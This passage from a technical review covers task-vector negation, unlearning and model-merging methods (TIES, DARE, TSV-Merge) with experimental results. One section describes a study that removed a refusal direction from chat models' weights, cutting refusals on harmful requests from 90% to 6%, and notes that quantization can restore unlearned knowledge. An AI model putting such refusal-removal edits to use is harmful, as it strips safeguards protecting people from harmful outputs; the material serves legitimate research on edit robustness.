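Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Their control task was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The largest model gave these average results:

| Model | Accuracy on target tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.8% | 75.5% |
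| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

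Gradient ascent trains the model to make the correct answers less likely. It does very badly in the table, but the comparison is uneven because this baseline had no adjustable λ. When Ilharco and colleagues moved the base weights only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model, they got a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than with negation. Much of negation's advantage in the table therefore comes from tuning the step size.

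Ilharco and colleagues also used negation to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, then chose the largest λ that kept perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text within 0.5 points of the base model's. To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 texts from each model with the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with an automatic classifier. For GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9.

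The random vector changed neither figure. Gradient ascent removed all the toxic texts but raised perplexity above 10¹⁰, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary English. Negation did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, which left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

The effect was smaller in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The drop in GPT-2 Small is only 12 texts out of 1,000, which could be chance, and the random vector brought that model down to 3.2%.

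Subtraction also worked better on some image tasks than on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on SUN397, a collection of scenes such as churches and towers, fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that SUN397 was too similar to ImageNet, the control task, but excluding similar ImageNet classes made little difference. Across tasks, they found that subtraction lowered accuracy more when fine-tuning had raised it more, and fine-tuning had raised it by 23 points on digits and 14 on scenes.

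They describe this as a limitation of the method. A model that already shows a behaviour strongly has little to learn from further examples, so τ poorly indicates which way to move. This is a serious problem for safety work, where an established behaviour may be the one that most needs removing. For such cases they suggest the scaled version of gradient ascent instead.

### Later tests on images and language

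Negation has improved considerably on the CLIP benchmark. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares several newer methods under the same 95% rule. With the largest CLIP model, subtracting an ordinary task vector left 19.0% accuracy on the target tasks. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the vector came from fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, and to 3.7% with a training penalty that reduces interference between task vectors. The paper's own method, which repeatedly adjusts a separate λ for each block of weights, reduced accuracy to 3.6% without labelled data and 2.1% with it. With ordinary task vectors, it only reached 15.2% and 12.6%, so how researchers train the vector seems to matter more than how finely they scale it.

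Subtraction has worked less well on language tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) also used the 95% rule. Subtracting ordinary task vectors lowered target accuracy from 65.5% to 20.6% in the largest CLIP model, but only from 51.7% to 41.5% in T5-Large, an older language model. The paper's own method, TaLoS, which fine-tunes only the weights that have the least influence on the model's output, lowered T5-Large's target accuracy to 37.2%.

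Iurada and colleagues conclude that it is inherently harder to remove a language task without harming the control task. Their averages don't fully support this. With ordinary task vectors, T5-Large's control score fell only from 45.7% to 45.5%, although the rule allowed it to fall to 43.4%. Perhaps the control score would have collapsed at the next value of λ, or the range of values was too narrow. Guessing may also limit how far scores on classification tasks can fall, since even a model that has lost all ability at the task will get some answers right.

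Several 2025 studies use negation as a baseline for unlearning in large language models, but with different settings. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the whole of τ, so λ = 1. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) does the same after training the copy until it overfits the text to be forgotten. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) scales τ by an adjustable factor. Longer training usually moves the weights further, so λ = 1 can mean a large edit in one study and a small one in another. If negation does badly as a baseline, the choice of λ may be the cause.

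An edit based on a single copy also depends on how that copy happened to be trained. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes a way to reduce this dependence by training several copies with different settings and combining their task vectors, keeping only the entries of τ that have the same sign in all of them. For example, if a weight changes by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 in three copies, its entry in the combined vector is zero.

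### Repeated deletion requests

The operator of a language model may receive a series of requests to delete information. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* and built their method on negation. One reason is that the ordinary training loss can't fall below zero, so training the copy eventually settles. Gradient ascent raises the loss, which has no upper limit, so it can keep pushing the weights away from their original values. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this contrast for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

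Each negation still does some damage, and the damage accumulates. A second problem arises when requests are similar, because removing the first text may weaken the model's memory of the second. The copy then has more to relearn, so its task vector is larger and the same λ removes too much. For example, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. If earlier unlearning has lowered p from 0.5 to 0.1, the gradient starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

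Wuerkaixi and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a milder form of gradient ascent rather than plain negation. They made a model forget five sets of data in sequence, and compared the damage with that from forgetting each set separately, starting from the original model each time. At a similar level of forgetting, the sequence did more damage, and the gap grew with each additional set.

Their method, ALKN, sets easier training targets for text that the model has already partly forgotten, and encourages different requests to change different weights. It kept more than 95% of the model's general ability after a sequence of requests, while some competing methods destroyed it completely. To measure general ability, they assembled text on many topics that the model had probably seen in pre-training. This is a broader check than a single benchmark, because a model can keep its benchmark score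 while losing knowledge elsewhere.

### What else the subtraction removes

A task vector includes every difference between the fine-tuned copy and the base model, including differences in topic, format, tone and fluency. A copy trained on toxic comments also learns to write like somebody commenting on a news site. Subtracting its task vector can therefore make the model worse at writing informal comments in general, and a perplexity test on Wikipedia text would probably not reveal this damage.

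One way to isolate the unwanted trait is to train a second copy on polite comments from the same site and subtract the difference between the two copies. Suppose one weight mainly affects insults and another mainly affects comment style. If the toxic copy changes them by (0.3, 0.2) and the polite copy by (−0.1, 0.2), the difference is (0.4, 0), and the change in style cancels. The traits won't separate so neatly in a real model. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) similarly obtains writing styles from the parameter differences between models trained on contrasting styles.

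Some abilities overlap so much that no λ removes one and spares the other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, created pairs of tasks that both involved telling odd digits from even ones, and used the digits' colours to control how the tasks were related. They started with a model that included the first task's vector, then looked for how much of the second task's vector to subtract to get the widest gap in accuracy between the tasks.

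| Relation between colour and answer | Best λ | Accuracy on task to keep | Accuracy on task to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour helps in only one task | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Colour gives the same answer in both tasks | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Colour gives opposite answers in the two tasks | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

In the second row, the best choice was to subtract nothing, because both tasks relied on the same association between colour and answer. Theoretical guarantees don't cover this case. For example, *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that negation hardly affects other tasks, but the proof assumes that their task vectors are nearly perpendicular to the subtracted one.

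Models partway between the base and the fine-tuned copy usually work well, but negation moves the weights away from the fine-tuned copy, where no training step has corrected errors. A model can pass the control test used to choose λ and still fail at something the test didn't cover.

### Low scores do not prove erasure

The last row of the digit experiment shows why a low score is weak evidence of forgetting. Guessing between odd and even would give about 50% accuracy. If a model scores 5%, reversing its answers would give 95%, so it still has the information needed to tell odd from even but uses it to give the opposite answer.

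This is harder to notice in language models because no test can include every prompt. GPT-2 Large's 0.8% rate of toxic texts was measured with only one opening phrase. Ilharco and colleagues also tested the edited models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts collected to provoke toxic text. Toxicity fell there too, but they report considerable room for improvement on the hardest prompts.

Small changes to the weights can also bring back what an edit seemed to remove. One such change is quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that quantization can restore unlearned knowledge. One possible reason is that rounding cancels small edits. If negation changes a weight from 1.0 to 0.85 and the nearest values the format can store are 0.5 and 1.0, the weight rounds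 back to 1.0. This is a good reason to test an edited model in the format in which people will run it.

### Recovery after further fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues' study, released in August 2026, asked whether edits to a model's weights survive later fine-tuning. The edits in the study were not task negations. They embedded steering vectors in the weights, without training a copy on the unwanted behaviour. To suppress refusals, for example, Glass and colleagues found a direction d of length 1 that separates harmful from harmless requests in the residual stream, and removed it from the matrices that write to the stream:

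W_edited = W − ddᵀW

In some of the models, they removed only part of this component. The edit changes each matrix by a rank-one matrix whose output direction is d, whereas negating a task vector usually changes every matrix along many directions.

They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on about 262,000 ordinary instruction examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and the edit lost an average of 69% of its effect. After reinforcement learning on different data, the average refusal rate was only 7%. Since both the data and the training settings differed, the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens such edits less than fine-tuning on instruction examples does.

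Glass and colleagues also fine-tuned the unedited models and found that the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. They take this as evidence that the training data didn't simply teach every model to refuse. But four of the five models already refused at least 96% of requests, which left almost no room for an increase. The rate for the fifth, SOLAR-10.7B, rose from 60% to 79%. The fine-tuning data may therefore have taught refusal directly as well as reviving behaviour the model had already learned.

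To find out whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, they measured how much of the original component along d had returned:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_base‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 0 means that none of it returned, and 1 means that it returned at full strength. The average over all 20 runs was 0.4%, including runs in which the behaviour barely recovered and runs with a second edit that shortened answers. In the runs where refusals came back, the average was only about 1%.

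Fine-tuning changed the weights along the direction d nearly three times as much as along random directions, but mostly in a pattern unlike the one the edit had removed. In SOLAR-10.7B, the clearest example, the edit lowered the refusal rate from 60% to 4% and fine-tuning raised it to 62%, yet fine-tuning cancelled only 0.79% of the edit.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at 1, so the strength is 2. An edit sets w₁ to 0, which reduces the strength to 1. Fine-tuning can then raise w₂ to 2, which restores the full strength while w₁ stays at 0. Somebody who checks only w₁ would see that the edit is intact and wrongly conclude that the behaviour is still suppressed.

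The result is evidence against the idea that a behaviour has one direction in weight space. Subtracting a direction may weaken the behaviour, but other combinations of weights can produce it again. Glass and colleagues haven't identified the combinations that brought refusals back. They measured only the matrices they had edited, so the recovery could depend on the query, key and value matrices, or on nonlinear interactions between layers. The study also doesn't show how long the effect of a task negation would last. Changing every matrix might leave fewer other ways to produce the behaviour than a rank-one edit does, or it might leave just as many.

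Experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that a direction in activations doesn't correspond directly to a direction in weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in the residual stream associated with broadly harmful answers. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning kept the rate of such answers at 0%, compared with 27.5% for removing random directions. Projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients made no difference. This may be because the gradient projection stops an update from writing along those directions itself, but other updates can still change the inputs to the base weights, which then write along them.

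*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that discouraging a model from strengthening selected internal features during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

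## Adding task vectors and limiting their interference

Task vectors can also add abilities to a model. Combining several fine-tunes this way is known as model merging, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe as a computationally efficient alternative to retraining or running several models together. The main difficulty is interference between the updates, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it.

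### One coefficient or several

With T task vectors and one shared coefficient, the merged model is

θ_new = θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

With separate coefficients, it is

θ_new = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Tτ_T

As with subtraction, the coefficients are chosen using held-out data, which must now cover every task. Trying 21 values of a shared λ means testing 21 models, but trying every combination of 21 values for eight separate coefficients would mean testing about 38 billion. Separate coefficients therefore need a more efficient search, or they must be divided into a few groups that each share one value.

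A merge can use the average of the task vectors instead of their sum, which changes only the scale. For example, λ = 0.4 applied to the sum of eight vectors gives the same model as λ = 3.2 applied to their average. Papers call both versions task arithmetic, so the same λ can produce edits of very different sizes.

### Addition and analogy in the 2022 experiments

Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors from the eight CLIP image classifiers they had used for negation, trying every subset of the eight. They measured normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Normalized accuracy averaged 98.9% when they merged two tasks and 91.2% for the best model with all eight vectors.

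"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" suggests that addition works because task vectors for different tasks are usually almost perpendicular. The highest cosine similarities were between related tasks, such as two kinds of satellite image classification. Raising the learning rate reduced the accuracy of merged models more than that of the individual fine-tuned models, so a model that works well alone may still merge badly.

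Ilharco and colleagues took T5-base models fine-tuned on four language tasks, one model per task, and tried to improve them by adding public task vectors. They tested 427 candidates and chose the best for each task on held-out data. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

An analogy combines three task vectors to approximate a fourth. If A is to B as C is to D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

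Suppose a developer wants to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Yelp reviews. The developer can train one copy of the model to classify the labelled Yelp reviews (C), another to predict the text of Amazon reviews (B), and a third to predict the text of Yelp reviews (A). The difference τ_B − τ_A should represent the change from Yelp's style and subject matter to Amazon's.

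Ilharco and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews this way with T5-base, compared with 90.8% from training on labelled Yelp reviews alone and 93.2% from training on labelled Amazon reviews. Accuracy improved in all six combinations of model size and target, but for T5-large on Yelp it rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%. They used one coefficient for the sentiment vector and another for the two text vectors, because giving the sentiment vector more weight worked better.

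### How updates conflict

Suppose one fine-tune changes two weights by (0.4, 0.2) and another changes them by (−0.3, 0.3). The sum is (0.1, 0.5). The merged model has only a quarter of the first fine-tune's change to the first weight. The second fine-tune's change is affected more, because it lowered that weight and the merge raises it. Both fine-tunes raised the second weight, but the merge raises it further than either did.

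Averaging gives (0.05, 0.25), which fixes the overshoot but shrinks the first change even more. It also reduces changes that only one task needs. If one fine-tune changes a weight by 0.4 and three others don't change it, the average change is 0.1.

### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method that deals with both dilution and opposite signs:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries in absolute value, usually the top 20%, and setting the others to zero.
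2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries from all the task vectors and take the sign of the total. This is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average only the entries with the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base weights.

The example has too few entries to trim, so it starts with electing a sign for each weight. The entries for the first weight, 0.4 and −0.3, add up to 0.1, so the elected sign is positive and only 0.4 remains. The entries for the second weight are both positive and average 0.25. With λ = 1, the merged change is (0.4, 0.25).

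The first task now gets its full change to the first weight, but the second task gets a change of 0.4 where it had learned −0.3, which is further from its own value than the 0.1 from plain addition. TIES resolves a conflict by keeping only the changes with the chosen sign, which helps overall only if the other tasks can perform well without the changes they lose. It chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude, not the one that more models share. For example, it chooses a positive sign for 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2, so a fine-tune with large weight changes can override several with small ones.

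Yadav and colleagues tested the method on seven language tasks with T5 and eight image tasks with CLIP. With λ tuned on held-out data, average scores were as follows:

| Model | T5-Base | T5-Large | Small CLIP | Large CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain addition | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
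| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES with tuned settings improved on plain addition everywhere but remained 8 to 17 points below the specialists. With fixed settings, it did worse than plain addition on T5-Base (69.7 against 73.2). Yadav and colleagues removed the steps of TIES one at a time, and fixing λ at 1 lowered performance the most in both set-ups. The size of the edit therefore matters at least as much as the way TIES handles conflicts.

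Choosing better signs could improve TIES considerably. In a test with eleven language tasks and fine-tunes that only rescale activations, TIES scored 66.4. The score rose to 72.0 when Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a model trained on all the tasks together, which itself scored 73.1. Anyone who has that model doesn't need to merge, so the result only indicates how much a better way of choosing signs could raise the score.

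### DARE

Fine-tuning changes many weights by small amounts, and a model often works without most of these changes. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DARE (Drop And REscale), which randomly sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.02 otherwise, so its average is still 0.002. The expected change in a matrix's output for any fixed input also stays the same.

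Any single random draw adds noise. If an output number changes by the sum of the products Δwⱼxⱼ, where Δwⱼ is a weight change and xⱼ is the matching input, the variance of the noise is

p/(1 − p) × Σⱼ(Δwⱼxⱼ)²

If 4,096 inputs contribute equally and in the same direction to the change in an output, the typical error is 4.7% of that change at p = 0.9 and 15.5% at p = 0.99. If the contributions partly cancel, the relative error is larger. The absolute error also grows in proportion to the weight changes. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that DARE works for supervised fine-tunes, whose weight changes are usually below 0.002, but fails after further pre-training has increased the changes to around 0.03. In their tests, a mathematics model with 70 billion parameters still worked well at p = 0.99, while versions with 7 and 13 billion did not.

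DARE makes it rarer for two task vectors to change the same weight. At p = 0.9, it keeps both entries for a given weight only 1% of the time. But it also makes the remaining entries ten times larger, so the expected sum is unchanged. The sum of (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.3) still averages (0.1, 0.5) over many random draws. DARE therefore can't remove a consistent conflict from plain addition, although it can make a difference with TIES, where the result depends on which entries remain.

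Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model and a mathematics model, both with 13 billion parameters. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and the percentage of problems solved in GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming):

| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction model | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Mathematics model | Not tested | 64.2 | Not tested |
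| Plain addition | 67.0 | 66.3 | 28.7 |
| Plain addition with DARE | 67.5 | 66.3 | 26.8 |
| TIES | 68.6 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| TIES with DARE | 68.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 |

As expected, DARE hardly changed the results of plain addition. Combining DARE with TIES more than doubled the mathematics score, but plain addition still scored much higher. The TIES model behaved much like the instruction model alone, perhaps because the instruction model's weight changes were larger and determined most of the signs that TIES elected.

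### Overlap between singular vectors

TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a list of separate numbers. But two updates can look unrelated by the cosine similarity of their task vectors and still use the same directions. Suppose that, for one matrix,

ΔW₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and ΔW₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ

where u₁ is perpendicular to u₂ and v₁ to v₂. The cosine similarity between ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ is zero, because the agreement on the first piece cancels the disagreement on the second. Their sum is 2u₁v₁ᵀ, so one piece has doubled and the other has vanished. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Marczak and colleagues that found this kind of hidden overlap in practice. In that study, cosine similarity was only weakly related to how much merging helped.

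Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, measure the overlap directly. They compute the SVD of each task's ΔW and place the left singular vectors of all the tasks side by side in one matrix U, the right singular vectors in V, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Their score, singular task interference (STI), is

STI = ‖(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)‖₁

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The entries of UᵀU are the cosine similarities between output directions, and those of VᵀV are the similarities between input directions. Subtracting I removes each vector's similarity with itself.

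If two tasks have one direction each, with singular values σ₁ and σ₂, the score simplifies to

STI = |u₁·u₂| × |v₁·v₂| × (σ₁ + σ₂)

With singular values of 4 and 2 and a similarity of 0.5 on both sides, STI is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5. For the earlier pair, whose cosine similarity was zero, STI is 4.

Tasks can still affect each other when STI is zero. If their output directions are perpendicular but their input directions are identical, STI is zero, yet every input that activates one task's change also activates the other's. The supplement to *Task Singular Vectors* notes that overlap can help or harm, but STI counts both equally.

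### Decorrelating the directions

Gargiulo and colleagues' merging method, TSV-Merge, has four steps for each weight matrix:

1. Compute the SVD of every task's ΔW and keep the strongest 1/T of its pieces, where T is the number of tasks.
2. Put the remaining left singular vectors side by side in U and the right ones in V, as for the score.
3. Replace U with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and do the same for V. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, the replacement is PQᵀ.
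4. Multiply the new U, the original singular values and the transpose of the new V, and add the result to the base weights.

Parameters that are not in matrices go through ordinary task arithmetic.

For example, if two tasks have output directions 60 degrees apart, step 3 turns each outward by 15 degrees to make them perpendicular. Keeping the first fixed would force the second to turn by 30 degrees, which would favour whichever task came first. Directions that start closer together have to turn further. If they are only 10 degrees apart, each turns by 40 degrees, even if both tasks had learned the same useful change.

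Truncation alone does not eliminate interference because, as *AdaRank* (2025) points out, a separate SVD for each task can leave correlations between the tasks' directions. But truncation helps decorrelation by reducing the number of directions that must be made perpendicular. A space with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 perpendicular directions, whereas eight full sets contain 6,144. Keeping an eighth of each set leaves exactly 768. *Model Merging* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why the two steps work so much better together. With the smallest CLIP model and eight tasks, plain task arithmetic reached 76.5% normalized accuracy. Truncation alone reached 75.2%, decorrelation alone 82.6%, and the two together 92.3%.

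The gains in ordinary accuracy were also large:

| Model | Small CLIP, 8 tasks | Small CLIP, 20 tasks | Large CLIP, 8 tasks | Large CLIP, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.3% | 56.1% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8% | 60.5% | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9% | 77.1% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Separate specialists | 92.8% | 91.4% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

TSV-Merge did well with a coefficient of 1 across these models and groups of tasks, so the coefficient didn't need tuning on held-out data. Interference was highest in the early layers, where Gargiulo and colleagues expect different tasks to share general features.

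### Public fine-tunes of language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether these methods help with the fine-tunes that people publish. They collected 12 public fine-tunes for each of four models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged 2 to 12 fine-tunes at a time and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. For each group size below 12, they drew 15 random groups and used the same groups for every method.

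They also tested three methods besides task arithmetic, TIES and TSV-Merge. Model Stock moves the average of the fine-tunes back towards the base model, and further when the fine-tunes differ more. Iso-C adds the task vectors and then sets all the singular values of each matrix to their mean. Subspace Boosting raises the weaker singular values of an update made by another method.

| Method | Change from base, 2 models merged | Change from base, 12 models merged |
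|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

These figures are changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, from a base of 55.3%. Task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged, and in all four families it beat the base model in every group of six or more. Most of the individual fine-tunes did not beat their base models, and on average they scored 1.11 points lower. With 12 models, the merge also beat the best single fine-tune in three of the four families, though one point is a small gain from combining that many models. Subspace Boosting made little difference to task arithmetic with 12 models but seriously reduced its accuracy with two.

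The version of task arithmetic that did so well averaged the task vectors. When Hitit and colleagues summed them instead, accuracy fell quickly as λ grew, even within the usual range. The 12 task vectors were nearly perpendicular. If 12 perpendicular vectors have equal lengths, their average is 1/√12, or about 0.29, times as long as each one, so the merged model stays close to the base.

TSV-Merge may do poorly partly because its update is so large. It keeps each task's strongest singular values at full strength, so its update can be up to √12 (about 3.5) times as long as a single task vector and up to 12 times as long as the average of the task vectors. Hitit and colleagues found that TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further than the other methods, and they link this to the loss of accuracy. They report testing different λ values for task arithmetic and TIES, but not for TSV-Merge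 or Iso-C, which they ran at λ = 1. TSV-Merge's usual setting clearly works badly on these models, but a smaller λ might do better.

### Why the image results may not carry over

The image and language experiments had different goals. Gargiulo and colleagues merged fine-tuned models and tested the result on the tasks those models were trained for. Fine-tuning had raised the small CLIP model's score on these tasks from 48.3% to 92.8%, so there were large gains to preserve. Hitit and colleagues wanted general improvement on benchmarks where most of the fine-tuned models were worse than the base, so preserving every update would also preserve the damage.

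Public fine-tunes can also have opposing purposes. The 12 Llama 3.2 3B models included one trained for safety and one edited to remove refusals. Subspace methods assume that each task has its own consistent directions, and Hitit and colleagues argue that this may not hold for a random collection of fine-tunes.

To test this explanation, they merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of Qwen3 4B and 8B. For the 8B model, merging all six gave nearly the same performance as merging only the three from the relevant field, with every method. For the 4B model, the gap was also small with plain averaging and TIES, but larger with Iso-C and boosted task arithmetic. This supports the idea that clearly separated subjects are easier to combine. The comparison doesn't measure all the performance lost by merging, because the baselines were themselves merges of three models rather than individual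 specialists.

Methods developed on supervised image classifiers also fit reinforcement learning poorly. Its updates are often sparse, and agents trained separately may change different weights, so averaging shrinks the changes that only one agent made. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 method called RAM that sorts weights by which agents changed them and enlarges the changes unique to one agent.

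## When task vectors combine and when they carry over to another model

Merging methods such as TIES and TSV-Merge address interference after fine-tuning has caused it. It would be more efficient to know beforehand which task vectors will combine well, which requires understanding why adding them works. This also helps explain when an update from one model will work in another.

### Weight disentanglement

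Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined the condition that a successful merge has to meet. Suppose one fine-tune of a base model classifies cars and another classifies handwritten digits. With both task vectors added, the model should treat a photograph of a car exactly as it would with the car vector alone, and a digit exactly as it would with the digit vector alone. It should treat every other image as the base model does. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x with weights θ, and no input belongs to both tasks, then

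f(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ + λ₁τ₁) for inputs of task 1
f(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ + λ₂τ₂) for inputs of task 2
f(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ) for all other inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. It concerns only whether each task vector changes the model's outputs on the other task's inputs, so a disentangled model can still perform badly. For example, two task vectors made entirely of zeros would satisfy all three equations.

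Real models meet the condition only approximately. The disentanglement error measures how far two tasks fall short of it:

1. Choose λ₁ and λ₂, and build three models: the base plus λ₁τ₁, the base plus λ₂τ₂, and the base plus both.
2. Run inputs from task 1 through the merged model and the model with only τ₁, and find the share of inputs on which their predictions differ.
3. Run inputs from task 2 through the merged model and the model with only τ₂, and find the same share.
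4. Add the two shares.

If the merged model changes its prediction on 4% of the car photographs and 7% of the digits, the error is 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 2. The test needs no labels because it only compares models' outputs. The definition also allows other measures of distance between outputs. A language model would need one of these because it produces probabilities over tokens rather than a single class. The error ignores inputs that belong to neither task, so a separate control task is still needed to detect damage elsewhere.

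Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the smallest CLIP model had low error close to the base weights and much higher error once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that the best λ for a sum of task vectors is below 1.

### The linear approximation

An earlier explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes in proportion. The first-order Taylor expansion around the base weights is

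f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·τ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If this were exact, the effects of two task vectors would add, since ∇f·(τ₁ + τ₂) = ∇f·τ₁ + ∇f·τ₂.

Two task vectors can interfere even when their effects on the output add. Suppose a model has two weights, its gradient on a car photograph is (2, 0.5), the car vector is (0.3, 0) and the digit vector is (0, 0.4). The car vector changes the output by 0.6 and the digit vector changes it by 0.2, so the total change is exactly 0.8. The 0.2 is interference, because the digit vector should not change the output for a car photograph. Disentanglement in a linear model therefore also requires ∇f(x; θ)·τ₂ to be zero on inputs from task 1 and ∇f(x; θ)·τ₁ to be zero on inputs from task 2.

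To test the linear explanation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models in the ordinary way on eight image tasks and put the resulting task vectors into the linear formula. They also trained other task vectors inside the linearized model, so that training accounted for the approximation. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks after adding all the vectors, and on the target task after subtracting one vector under the rule that preserves 95% of control accuracy.

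| Method | Small CLIP, addition | Small CLIP, subtraction | Large CLIP, addition | Large CLIP, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 48.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 24.0% | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearized afterwards | 57.1% | 14.8% | 75.2% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning in the linearized model | 76.5% | 10.9% | 88.5% | 7.9% |

Linearizing the ordinary task vectors afterwards lowered the small model's addition score by 14 points. The merged model was therefore using nonlinear effects, so the linear account can't be the full explanation. Yet the linearized version forgot more of the subtracted task, and under addition it kept more of its single-task accuracy (81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary model). Its tasks interfered less with each other, but the single-task models it was built from were much less accurate.

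Training inside the linearized model closes most of that gap. It raised accuracy after task vectors were added by 3.4 to 5.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on model size. The resulting model is no longer an ordinary network, since each prediction requires the base model's output plus a directional derivative. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, this multiplies the compute needed to train and run the model by a constant factor.

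They also looked for the reason that the effects stay separate. In the linearized model, each training example changes the weights along its own gradients, so its influence on a new input x′ depends on the kernel

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

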